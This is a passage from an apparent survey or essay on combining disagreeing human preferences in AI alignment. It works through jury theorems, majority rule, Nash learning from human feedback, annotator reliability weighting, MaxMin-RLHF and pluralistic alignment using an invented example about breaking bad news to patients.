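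This result is compatible with Gölz and colleagues' proof that one comparison per person can leave the learner unable to find the best average, because the two rest on different assumptions. The hard case in Gölz and colleagues' proof combines a few people with strong feelings and many who hardly care about anything. Ge and colleagues exclude such a population by giving everyone weights of the same length and letting the developer ask about every direction, so nobody in their model can care more about answers in general than anybody else does. This makes the mathematics work, but a developer would want to find out whether some people care more than others, and the model assumes they don't.

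Saravanan and colleagues propose asking people the same question twice, which needs no assumptions about features but takes more data. In their set-up, about 9,000 repeated answers, plus a larger number of ordinary ones, guarantee a correct diagnosis of a single question with 95% confidence, though far fewer were enough in their simulations. If the developer instead asks different questions that share features, they can learn about many answers at once, provided the features capture what people care about.

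Developers could also collect more than a simple choice between two answers. Ge and colleagues show that a single graded comparison per person, which records whether someone's preference exceeds a fixed strength, can replace the two ordinary ones. Halpern and colleagues mention asking people for the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, since a slow choice may be a close one. A graded comparison only works if "strongly prefer" means the same thing to everybody, and response times vary for many reasons besides strength of preference.

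### Can anyone compare intensities between people?

Averaging values assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth as much as another's. Arrow wrote that adding one individual's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". On this view, there is no fact about whether one patient's wish for candour is stronger than another's wish for comfort. Even perfect measurements of each person's feelings wouldn't help, because they would have no common unit.

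Others find this too sceptical, because people often make rough comparisons of how much things matter to different people. Hardly anyone would say that a chatbot user's slight annoyance at reading about the Pell Grant matters as much as another user's chance of affording college. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow for measurable and comparable utilities, which let researchers study what follows from different assumptions about them.

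Refusing to compare the strength of different people's preferences can also have odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases. In the first, a reform would take money from Peter, who is rich, and give it to Paul, who is poor. In the second, the reform is the same, but Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favours the reform and Peter opposes it in both cases, so a rule based only on who prefers what must treat the cases alike. Someone who can judge how much the money matters to each man has a reason to treat them differently. The example does not prove that we can compare intensities, though, because someone who cares directly about equality has a reason to do so too.

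Developers who average people's values have to choose a scale, and the choice can affect the result. One option is to stretch each person's values so that their least favourite answer gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. In the bad-news example with the new values, this lowers A's average from 0.955 to 0.55, still ahead of C's, which stays at 0.505. If the 55 had valued C at 0.2 instead of 0.1, stretching would have put C ahead. Stretching also treats the 45, who would be content with any answer, as if they had as much at stake as everyone else.

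Developers could instead infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, but an attentive annotator with mild preferences may then seem to care more than a distracted one with strong preferences. If developers ask people directly, anyone who knows that strong feelings count for more has a reason to exaggerate them, like the annotator in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example.

A developer often needs only a rough comparison between the two groups' scales. With the original values, C has the higher average unless a given difference on the 45 observers' scale matters less than about an eighth as much as the same difference on the 55 observers' scale. With the new values, A stays ahead unless a difference on the 45 observers' scale matters more than 11 times as much. Someone could therefore be very unsure how to compare the two groups and still be confident about the right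 answer in each case. It is harder to find out which set of values people really have, because their rankings are identical in both.

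## When should the learner follow the majority?

A learner that can't see how strongly people feel can still count how many are on each side. The two classic arguments for following the majority are that it is likely to be right and that majority rule is fair. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a learner may be able to rely on one and not the other.

### When the question has a right answer

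Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every observer has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct answer, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them alone. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

If each observer is wrong more often than right, adding observers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right in three situations.

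| Observers | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but all using the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

In the last column, the shared evidence is sound on three quarters of questions and misleading on the rest. Each observer is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. The majority in a group of 101 is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so adding more people can't raise its accuracy above 75%.

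The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) uses the term "common causes" for influences that voters share, such as evidence, concepts, methods, and even noise or heat in the room. A secret ballot doesn't remove them, because people who have never met can still make the same mistake. The entry therefore rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

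Copying causes a similar problem. If 99 observers each repeat one of three independent sources, with 33 observers to a source, their majority is right only 65% of the time, no more often than a majority of three independent people. Preschoolers often overlook this when they side with a larger group.

Majority labels are safest when annotators can check an answer themselves, as with simple arithmetic. They are riskier when a wrong answer looks better than the right one, as when a fluent explanation contains an error that only a specialist would notice. Most annotators may then do worse than chance, and hiring more of them would make the majority more likely to choose the wrong label.

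### A fair way to choose between two options

In 1952 Kenneth May defended majority rule without assuming that there is a right answer. He considered rules that take everyone's votes on two options and return a winner or a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists his four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats voters equally, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
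- It treats the options equally, so if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It responds to votes, so an option never loses ground by gaining a vote, and one extra vote breaks a tie.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. A rule that treats voters equally can use only the number of votes on each side. With 100 voters, a 50–50 split must be a tie, because swapping the options produces the same split. If one voter then moves to option A, A must win, and it must keep winning as more voters join.

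Giving experts extra votes would break the condition that the rule treats voters equally. Requiring two thirds of the votes for one option but not the other would break the condition that it treats options equally. Treating options unequally can be justified, as when a court presumes a defendant innocent. An infant who gives a frown more weight than a smile also treats the options unequally, since this favours avoiding a toy over touching it.

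May's theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. Following a randomly drawn voter also treats voters and options equally, and every vote changes the odds. So equal treatment alone does not require that 55 people out of 100 get their way every time.

### Which argument fits a disagreement about values?

The jury theorem applies to values only if a value judgment can be correct. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the theorem's "main metaphysical assumption".

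Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have answers that a majority could be right about. Moral realists believe some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks. If they are right, people's verdicts on whether a doctor may soften bad news could be evidence about a moral fact. Expressivists believe moral judgments express attitudes such as approval. On a simple version of this view, there is nothing for a majority to be right about. Relativists believe moral claims are true only relative to some standard, such as a culture's. A relativist could use a vote to find out what a culture's standard is, but not to show that another culture is mistaken.

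Even a realist needs to know how often people are right about morality. A developer can't measure this the way they can test annotators' arithmetic, because ethics has no agreed answer key. Suppose a learner starts out undecided between frank figures (A) and gentle ones (C), and treats each observer's choice in the 55–45 split for A as independent evidence about which is right. If it assumes each observer is right 60% of the time, it will be 98% sure of A. If it assumes 51%, it will be 60% sure, and if it assumes 49%, it will favour C.

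Shared influences, including upbringing, religion and law, also strongly shape people's moral views. Many societies once widely accepted slavery, and polling more of their members would not have exposed the error.

The argument from May's theorem avoids these difficulties because it applies whether or not there are moral facts. Even moral realists may think that people who can't agree on the facts owe each other an equal say. But the theorem is about a group that has to make one decision. It gives a developer a good reason to follow the majority when choosing a single default for everybody, and much less reason when an assistant could give different people different answers.

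### When there are more than two answers

With three or more options, the simplest extension of majority rule is to choose the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In the bad-news example, frank figures (A) are the Condorcet winner because they beat both the gentle answer (C) and evasive reassurance (B) by 55 votes to 45. A still wins if B is removed, whereas under Borda's rule removing B would change the winner from C to A.

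If majorities form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner. In 1965, Germain Kreweras proposed choosing by lottery, and Peter Fishburn later developed the idea. A maximal lottery sets each option's probability so that no option would get more votes, on average, than the lottery's pick.

Suppose that among 100 people, A beats B by 20 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 30. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

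| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1/6 |
| B | 30 | 1/2 |
| C | 20 | 1/3 |

We can check this by comparing the lottery with A. Half the time the lottery picks B, which loses to A by 20 votes. A third of the time it picks C, which beats A by 30, and otherwise it picks A and ties. The average margin is zero, as it is against B and C.

If an exact copy of an option is added, the lottery picks the option or its copy as often as it picked the option before. But Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however close the copy is. If 51 people slightly prefer a new wording of a Condorcet winner, and the new wording also beats everything else, all of the old wording's probability moves to the new one.

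### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a way to train language models, called Nash learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. Train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. It doesn't give each answer its own score, so it can represent cycles.
2. Have the language model compete against a rival, often an earlier version of itself, with the preference model as the judge.
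3. Adjust the language model until no rival beats it more than half the time.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where π′ is any rival policy. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because a rival could simply copy it. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps both policies close to the starting model.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. As before, η measures how strongly people's choices depend on how much they value the answers. Let v(y) be answer y's average value and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, where σ is the logistic function. The proof relies on the inequality

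share who prefer y to z − ½ ≤ η(¼ v(y) − ℓ v(z))

Now draw y from the Nash policy and z from the policy with the highest average value. The Nash policy wins at least half of these contests, so the left side is at least zero on average. Rearranging gives

v(best)/v(Nash) ≤ 1/(4ℓ)

The right side equals the lower bound that applies to every rule, so no rule can have a better guarantee. When η is 10, Nash learning achieves at least a fifth of the best possible average value. When training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the guarantee still holds relative to policies that stay equally close to that model. Ordinary RLHF can lose exponentially more in that setting.

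Nash learning also tolerates some errors in the preference model. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning still finds the Condorcet winner when the preference model gets the percentages wrong, as long as the model gets the winner of each head-to-head vote right.

### When the minority cares more

In the bad-news example, if all 100 observers always choose the answer they value more, Nash learning gives frank figures (answer A) every time. The 45 people in the minority value that answer at zero. Compared with answer C, A is worth only 0.1 more to each of the 55 people in the majority, but 1 less to each of the 45. The objection from intensity is that majority rule gives these differences equal weight.

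If people chose less consistently, the result would be different, because the vote would partly reflect how strongly they prefer each option. With η = 10, the 55 would choose A over C only 73% of the time, while the 45 would almost always choose C. C would then win by about 60% to 40%, and Nash learning would choose it. A wins only if η is above about 23.

Majoritarians can answer with the Rae–Taylor theorem. If you are equally likely to favour either of two options, and everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule gives you the best chance of getting what you want. It also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, total value is highest if each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. By that standard C beats A, since 45 × 1 is far more than 55 × 0.1.

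A majoritarian can accept this result but doubt that a developer could measure how much each person has at stake, especially if people can gain influence by exaggerating. This doubt is a good reason to count votes equally when nobody knows who cares more, but a much weaker one when the difference is obvious, as when an answer would terrify some patients and mildly disappoint others.

### When the same people always lose

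The Rae–Taylor argument also depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Suppose an assistant follows the majority on 100 questions, each of which splits 100 people 55–45. If the sides are drawn at random each time, everyone loses about 45 times. If the same 45 people are always in the minority, they lose all 100 times and the other 55 never lose. Both cases produce 4,500 individual losses, so a learner that only minimizes the total would score both cases the same. The objection from permanent minorities is that people can have an equal vote and still never influence the result.

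Defenders of majority rule have several replies. Coalitions shift, so people who disagree about frankness may agree about something else. People who lose a vote can try to persuade others. Rights can protect a minority's most important interests without changing how votes count. If the 45 in the minority got their way, even more people would lose.

Most of these replies suit a legislature better than a preference dataset. Annotators who never meet can't persuade each other or trade votes, and a trained model keeps giving the majority's answer until somebody retrains it. The last reply also assumes that the same decision must apply to everybody, which is true of a law but often not of a chatbot's answer.

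Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average over the whole population, not the average within each group. Their method gives every group on a chosen list the same guarantee, even if the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

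If an assistant knew which side each patient was on, it could give A to the 55 and C to the 45, and everyone would get the answer they value at 1. But the developer has to list the groups in advance, and the assistant must be able to tell who belongs to them. Using smaller groups also requires more data. If the assistant's information about its users is unrelated to their preferences, the method can't improve on the worst-case guarantee.

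### How training turns a lean into near-uniform behaviour

Permanent minorities fare worse if training turns a narrow majority into a near certainty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. If 51% of people prefer one answer to another, a perfect reward model scores the preferred answer slightly higher. A language model trained only to maximise that score will give that answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents the same result as a theorem.

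The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this effect. If people split 55–45 between A and C and the starting model gives both equally often, training with a fairly strong penalty (β = 1) reproduces the split, while a weak one (β = 20) makes the model give A 98% of the time.

But the penalty also preserves the starting model's own bias. With β = 1,

odds of A after training = starting odds of A × odds of A among people

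If the starting model gave A 90% of the time, the trained model would give it 92% of the time. If the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 12%, even though most people prefer A. Collapse can therefore favour the minority's answer. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, the models' relative probabilities for the two answers were often close to 0 or 1, so people's preferences could have little effect on the outcome in those cases.

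Their remedy replaces most of the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over plausible answers, so that the ideal policy matches the reward model's predicted split. It reduced the mismatch by 29% on one model but more than doubled the length of that model's answers. A policy that matches the reward model can also still fail to match people. In the bad-news example, the fitted rewards wrongly predict that most people would choose C over A.

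Nash learning can also collapse to a single answer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that without ties or a penalty, it settles on one answer if there is a Condorcet winner and otherwise mixes at least three answers. They also show that if people's rankings are sufficiently random, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of possible answers grows, which they see as good for minorities. With three annotators and n answers, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

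That seems optimistic, because real preferences are often structured, which makes a Condorcet winner more likely. A mixture may also contain nothing the minority wants. For example, if three wordings of the frank answer form a cycle and each beats C by 55 votes to 45, Nash learning will alternate among the three and never give C. Shi and colleagues prove that changing how the game scores wins can't, in general, make Nash learning reproduce the population's split.

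Studies of trained models have found very uniform behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on about 2,300 social dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. Ten people chose between the actions in each dilemma, and each model answered it 20 times. When people split about evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 91% of its answers on average.

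Switching to another assistant would seldom help. When researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, on average at least 83% of the models gave the same answer, even on the most divisive dilemmas. If each model had chosen between two answers at random, the larger side would have averaged 62%.

The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, so the results don't show how often models would normally present both sides. The results also don't show that preference training caused the uniformity. Taubenfeld and colleagues worry that a model that advises millions of people can push them all the same way on questions where people are divided. They don't argue that an assistant should choose its advice at random to match public opinion, since users value consistency.

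Even when at least eight of the ten people agreed, some of the most advanced models recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of cases.

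## When should some people count for more than others?

Majority rule gives every vote the same weight, so in the bad-news example frank figures (A) beat the gentle answer (C) by 55 votes to 45. If each of the 45 counts w times as much as each of the 55, C wins when

45w > 55

Any weight w above 55/45, or about 1.22, therefore changes the result. Since this is a modest adjustment, a learner needs a good reason for its weights. Some observers may be more likely to be right, some may speak for people the sample left out, and some may have much more to lose.

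### Weighting people by how often they are right

When a question has a correct answer and the learner knows how reliable each person is, there is a best way to weight their votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush. If people make mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the chance of error is lowest when each vote has the weight

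log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the person's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. Two people who are each right 60% of the time get 0.81 together, so the more reliable person outvotes them. It would take six such people to win. A person who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a vote from that person counts against the option it supports.

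Small differences in reliability can change the result. If each of the 55 is right 60% of the time, C wins once each of the 45 is right slightly more than 62% of the time. Nobody could measure a gap that small on questions about breaking bad news, even if those questions have right answers.

Estimating reliability is also hard on ordinary factual questions. Someone who gets all ten test questions right has an estimated p of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. When there are few test questions, Berend and Kontorovich consider using the estimated p minus one half as the weight instead. This prevents any one person from dominating, but it also prevents the rule from taking full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

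*Towards Group Learning* (2022) models how fallible people judge the reliability of experts. A judge's estimate is in effect how often the judge and the expert agree. To a judge who is right 80% of the time, an expert who is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 74% of the time, so the expert's weight falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A judge who is usually wrong would give the same expert a negative weight.

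### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers often have no test questions with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same difficulty with patient records, which contain errors although nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method estimates the truth and the observers' error rates together. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, set out a version with these steps:

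1. Guess the true answer to each question by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and work out how often each annotator gives each label when a particular answer is true. Work out how common each true answer is, too.
3. Use these rates to estimate the true answers again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. The probability that t is the true answer is proportional to

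(how common t is) × (chance of annotator 1's label if t is true) × (chance of annotator 2's label if t is true) × …

The method can find a careless annotator without an answer key, because careless answers match other annotators' answers less often. It also estimates each person's particular errors, such as a habit of choosing "tie" to avoid committing. But it assumes that every question has one true answer and that annotators err independently.

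### How a consistent minority comes to look incompetent

Suppose the 100 observers answer many questions, each with a frank option and a gentle one in random order. The 55 always choose the frank option and the 45 always choose the gentle one. The majority vote in step 1 marks the frank option as correct every time. Step 2 therefore scores the 55 as always right and the 45 as always wrong. Step 3 then treats the 45 votes for a gentle answer as evidence that the frank one is correct.

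Starting from the gentle answers would have fitted the votes equally well and would have made the 55 look incompetent. The only thing in the 55's favour is that there are more of them. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this use of agreement between annotators "a popularity contest for labels".

In a more realistic case, the two groups might agree on 80 questions of fact and disagree on 20 questions of value. The minority would look 80% accurate, and its members would lose influence even on the factual questions, although they know as much about those as anyone else. Annotators who knew how the developer was scoring them would also have a reason to give the answers they expect from others.

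Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran the method on two datasets in which people had rated chatbot content as safe or unsafe. In one, where more than 100 people had rated each item, the method assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 98% of items, however divided the raters were. Across the two datasets, it estimated that people recognise unsafe items 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61%. Kohli concludes that the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

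Kohli acknowledges that someone who believes each item has a true label could answer that the method was doing its job. The result also concerns the less common label, which different people may have chosen for different items, so it doesn't show that any particular group lost influence.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies similar weighting to the training of language models. It uses the Dawid–Skene approach to infer a "latent true preference" for each comparison, then gives less weight to comparisons that divide reliable annotators. The paper reports better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. But its formula never reduces a comparison's weight below half the maximum. If all 100 observers looked equally reliable, the 55–45 split would still push the model towards A with more than half the force of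 a unanimous vote.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At 1, the method treats the annotator's choice as correct; at one half, it ignores the choice; and below one half, it trains the model towards the answer the annotator rejected. That makes sense if the annotator misread the instructions and clicked the wrong button, but if they have unusual values, the model learns the opposite of what they want.

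Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting annotators by how consistently they answer when the timing, wording or order of a question changes. This measure of reliability avoids punishing dissent, because a person who disagrees with everyone else but always answers the same way would keep full weight. Consistent answers aren't necessarily right, so the method protects a consistent minority without giving it any special authority.

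Sometimes it is reasonable to treat departures from the group as errors. Kitch and Shah call it a bias when a conference reviewer combines a paper's scores on separate criteria differently from reviewers as a whole. A conference may want to hold every paper to one standard, and its reviewers have agreed to apply it. But members of the public who say how they would like to hear bad news haven't agreed to apply a shared standard.

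### Demonstrators with different goals

Imitation learning has a similar method, called IRLEED, which researchers first released in 2024. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators pursue versions of one true reward. Each demonstrator has a personal bias, which distorts the reward, and a level of precision, which measures how reliably the person acts on it:

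chance of a course of action ∝ exp(precision × (true reward + personal bias))

The learner estimates all three quantities from the demonstrations. More precise demonstrators have more influence on its estimate of the true reward. In a simulated grid world with five imperfect demonstrators, the resulting behaviour earned 30.3% more on average than behaviour learned by maximum-entropy IRL, which treats every demonstrator as equally good. The method also did better on several control tasks and two Atari games.

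These tests had a true reward to recover, as a game with a score does, but doctors who disagree about frankness may not share one. Suppose 55 equally precise doctors value frankness at +1 and 45 value it at −1. Any shared reward fits the data equally well, because the doctors' personal biases can make up the difference. Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty on large biases, partly to stop the learner from attributing everything to bias. If the penalty is the sum of the squared biases, it is smallest when the shared value is the average, 0.1. The learner would then give frankness almost no value and treat all 100 doctors as badly biased.

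Precision also differs from good judgment. A doctor who always withholds the figures is more precise than one who adapts to each patient in ways the data don't record. Beliaev and Pedarsani say they cannot guarantee that their method recovers the true reward.

### Matching the people a system will affect

Even perfectly reliable annotators may be the wrong people to ask if they differ from the people the result will affect. Survey researchers often correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

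Suppose 80 of the 100 observers are under 50. Of those 80, 50 prefer A, but only 5 of the 20 older observers do. If 80% of the patients who receive this diagnosis are over 50, each older observer should count four times and each younger one a quarter of a time. With these weights, support for A falls from 55% to 32.5%, and C wins.

This correction makes the estimate less precise. The 20 older observers now carry 80% of the weight, so the panel is about as informative as 31 people with equal weights. The correction also assumes that those 20 resemble older patients in general. Recruiting more older patients would be better than giving extra weight to a few.

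Leaving preference data unadjusted is also a way of weighting people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that standard RLHF gives a preference more influence the more often it appears in the dataset. An annotator who labels ten times as many comparisons as a colleague counts about ten times as much, merely for having worked longer.

Reweighting requires someone to decide which groups matter, and even a natural-looking group may be deeply divided. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, an official category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A dataset with the right number of Malaysians could therefore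 strongly favour either position, depending on which Malaysians it included. Ethnic quotas would help, but a single Malay annotator still couldn't represent all Malays, since more than a quarter of the Malay respondents did not support the privileges.

In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer explicitly chooses who should sit on an imaginary jury and in what proportions. For a filter that detects online abuse, the jury might include many women and Black people, since they are frequent targets. A model trained on individual annotators' labels predicts how each juror would vote, and the jury's combined verdict becomes the filter's decision. When practitioners chose their own juries, the verdicts differed from the standard classifier's in 14% of cases.

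This depends on predicting individuals' judgments, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) described a single network trained to predict several annotators' labels separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a technique that makes it easier to add people. The developer first learns a small set of basic reward functions from many annotators, then represents each new person as a weighted mixture of those functions. Estimating a new person's weights takes only a few comparisons.

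A simulated juror can still be wrong about the person it stands for. If the basic reward functions come from annotators who don't care about a certain religious rule, no mixture of those functions will represent someone who does. A model that relies too much on demographic labels may also predict a stereotype. The developer could check by asking some of the real people how they would vote.

### Putting the worst-off group first

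A representative sample can still leave a small group badly off, because a group that makes up 5% of the population gets 5% of the weight. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to whichever group the system serves worst. The method sorts people into groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing, much as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted demonstrators by goal. It then finds the group that gets the least reward from the language model's current answers and trains the language model to serve that group better, switching whenever another group becomes the worst off.

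In symbols, training looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over groups of (the group's average reward from π)

with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the bad-news example, C is the best single answer:

| Answer | Value to each of the 55 | Value to each of the 45 | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frank | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: gentle | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
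| B: evasive | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rule doesn't depend on group size, so C would also win if 99 people favoured A and one favoured C. If the assistant can vary its answers, it does slightly better under the rule by giving A once in every 11 conversations. Both groups then average 0.909. For a gain of 0.009, some patients in the smaller group would hear the answer they dread most.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing.

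They then compared the trained language models with the starting model. The minority's preferred style won 45.1% of comparisons after ordinary training on the ten-to-one data and 60.0% after MaxMin training. The majority did no worse under MaxMin, at 57.5% compared with 55.1%. These tests used 50 prompts, old models and a GPT-4 judge. The simulated groups were also distinct enough for the procedure to sort everyone correctly within four rounds, but real people may not divide so clearly.

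A small group is hard to protect when the learner has little data about it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the experiments, in which most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin served the minority poorly when it made up less than about 20% of the population, because the minority's reward model had too little data. Their own method uses everyone's choices to learn which traits people care about, and uses each group's data only to estimate how much that group values each trait. It won up to 20% more often than MaxMin.

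*PAFO* (2026) also uses the majority's data, training a reward model on everybody's choices and then further on the minority's alone. According to the survey *RLHF* (2025), another method, which is group-robust, repeatedly shifts weight during training towards the groups whose choices the model fits worst. The survey reports that this method narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% without reducing the average win rate. *MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin training can be unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

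A deeper problem with identifying the worst-off group is that people's choices can't show whether two groups' zeros represent the same level of welfare. Adding 1 to all of the 45's scores would not change any prediction about their choices, but the rule would then choose A, because A would be worth 1 to both groups while C would still be worth 0.9 to the 55. The developer therefore has to fix a zero point for each group, for instance by giving its least favourite answer a score of 0, as the table does.

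A group may also look badly served because its members care little or answer carelessly. A method that gives extra weight to groups whose choices it predicts poorly could end up fitting random clicks. Checking whether people give the same answer when asked the same question twice would help rule this out.

Critics of strict priority for the worst-off object that it ignores everyone else. It would take almost everything from 99 people to raise one person's value from 0.30 to 0.31. A less extreme rule gives the worst-off extra but limited weight. In the bad-news example, it would hardly matter which of these rules a developer chose, because C also has the highest average. But the size of the extra weight would decide cases in which a small gain for a few people means a large loss for many others.

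### Who sets the weights?

The next table applies different reasons for weighting to the same 55–45 split. The assumptions are invented, but someone could defend each of them.

| Assumption | Weight of each of the 45 compared with each of the 55 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 1 | A |
| The 55 are right 65% of the time and the 45 are right 60% | 0.65 | A |
| The 55 are right 60% of the time and the 45 are right 65% | 1.53 | C |
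| 60% of patients agree with the 45 | 1.83 | C |
| The choice matters ten times as much to each of the 45 | 10 | C |

Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the votes can therefore choose the outcome. At present that person is usually the developer, who knows the data and can act quickly. A developer may also have a commercial reason to favour the users who pay the most, and people outside the company may never find out which weights it used.

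Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that a democratic process should set the weights given to different people, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. They want to prevent developers from using technical arguments to override the public. They count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including people who never use it. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent those who lack the expertise to take part.

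One objection is that the council needs a voting rule too, and somebody has to choose its members. People could answer this by starting with equal votes and using them to agree on unequal weights, as when citizens approve a constitution that gives small regions extra seats. But if the 55 already know that equal weights will give them frank answers, they can vote for equal weights and win. The council would do better to settle the weights before it knows how people divide on particular questions, because its members would then have to consider that they might be in the minority.

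People also have a reason to exaggerate their grievances if they know that doing so brings them more weight. Suppose the learner applies the MaxMin rule to people's own ratings, and the 55 falsely rate the gentle answer at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The rule would then give A in 47% of conversations instead of 9%. The 55 would gain about 0.04 each, and the 45 would lose about 0.38. A group could also gain by persuading the developer to treat it as separate, since the rule doesn't separately protect a group that has been merged into a larger one.

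A developer can make it harder for people to lie about their stake by tying weights to facts that others can check. A serious diagnosis, for example, is easier to verify than strong feelings about candour. Capping the weights would also limit what anyone could gain by lying. But some people with a great deal at stake have no document to prove it, and a low cap would give too little weight to those who really stand to lose the most.

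Publishing the weight at which the result changes would also help. People who disagree about whether the 45 should count twice or ten times as much can still agree on C, since both weights are well above 1.22. They would need to settle on a weight only if their proposed weights fell on both sides of 1.22.

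## Should the learner keep the disagreement instead of resolving it?

Giving some people extra weight can change which answer the learner chooses, but every patient still gets the same answer. Under the pluralistic approach, the learner keeps both sets of values from the bad-news example, so it could give frank figures (A) to patients who want them and the gentle answer (C) to the others.

### Three forms of pluralism

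Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a language model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. Political scientists use the term "Overton window" for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that the user or developer names, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
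- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.

The next table uses the original invented values and supposes that patients divide in the same way as the 100 observers.

| Approach | What patients hear | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A for everyone | 0.55 |
| Distributional pluralism | A for a random 55%, C for the rest | 0.73 |
| Compromise | C for everyone | 0.945 |
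| Steerable pluralism | Whichever of A and C the patient prefers | 1 |

Overton pluralism is missing because it doesn't fit this case. An answer that set out both A and C would give everyone the figures, including the 45 who dread them. Overton pluralism works better for questions like whether eating meat is wrong, where seeing several views can help someone think. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models already do this to some extent, because their longer answers tend to mention several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model specifically to do this. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers.

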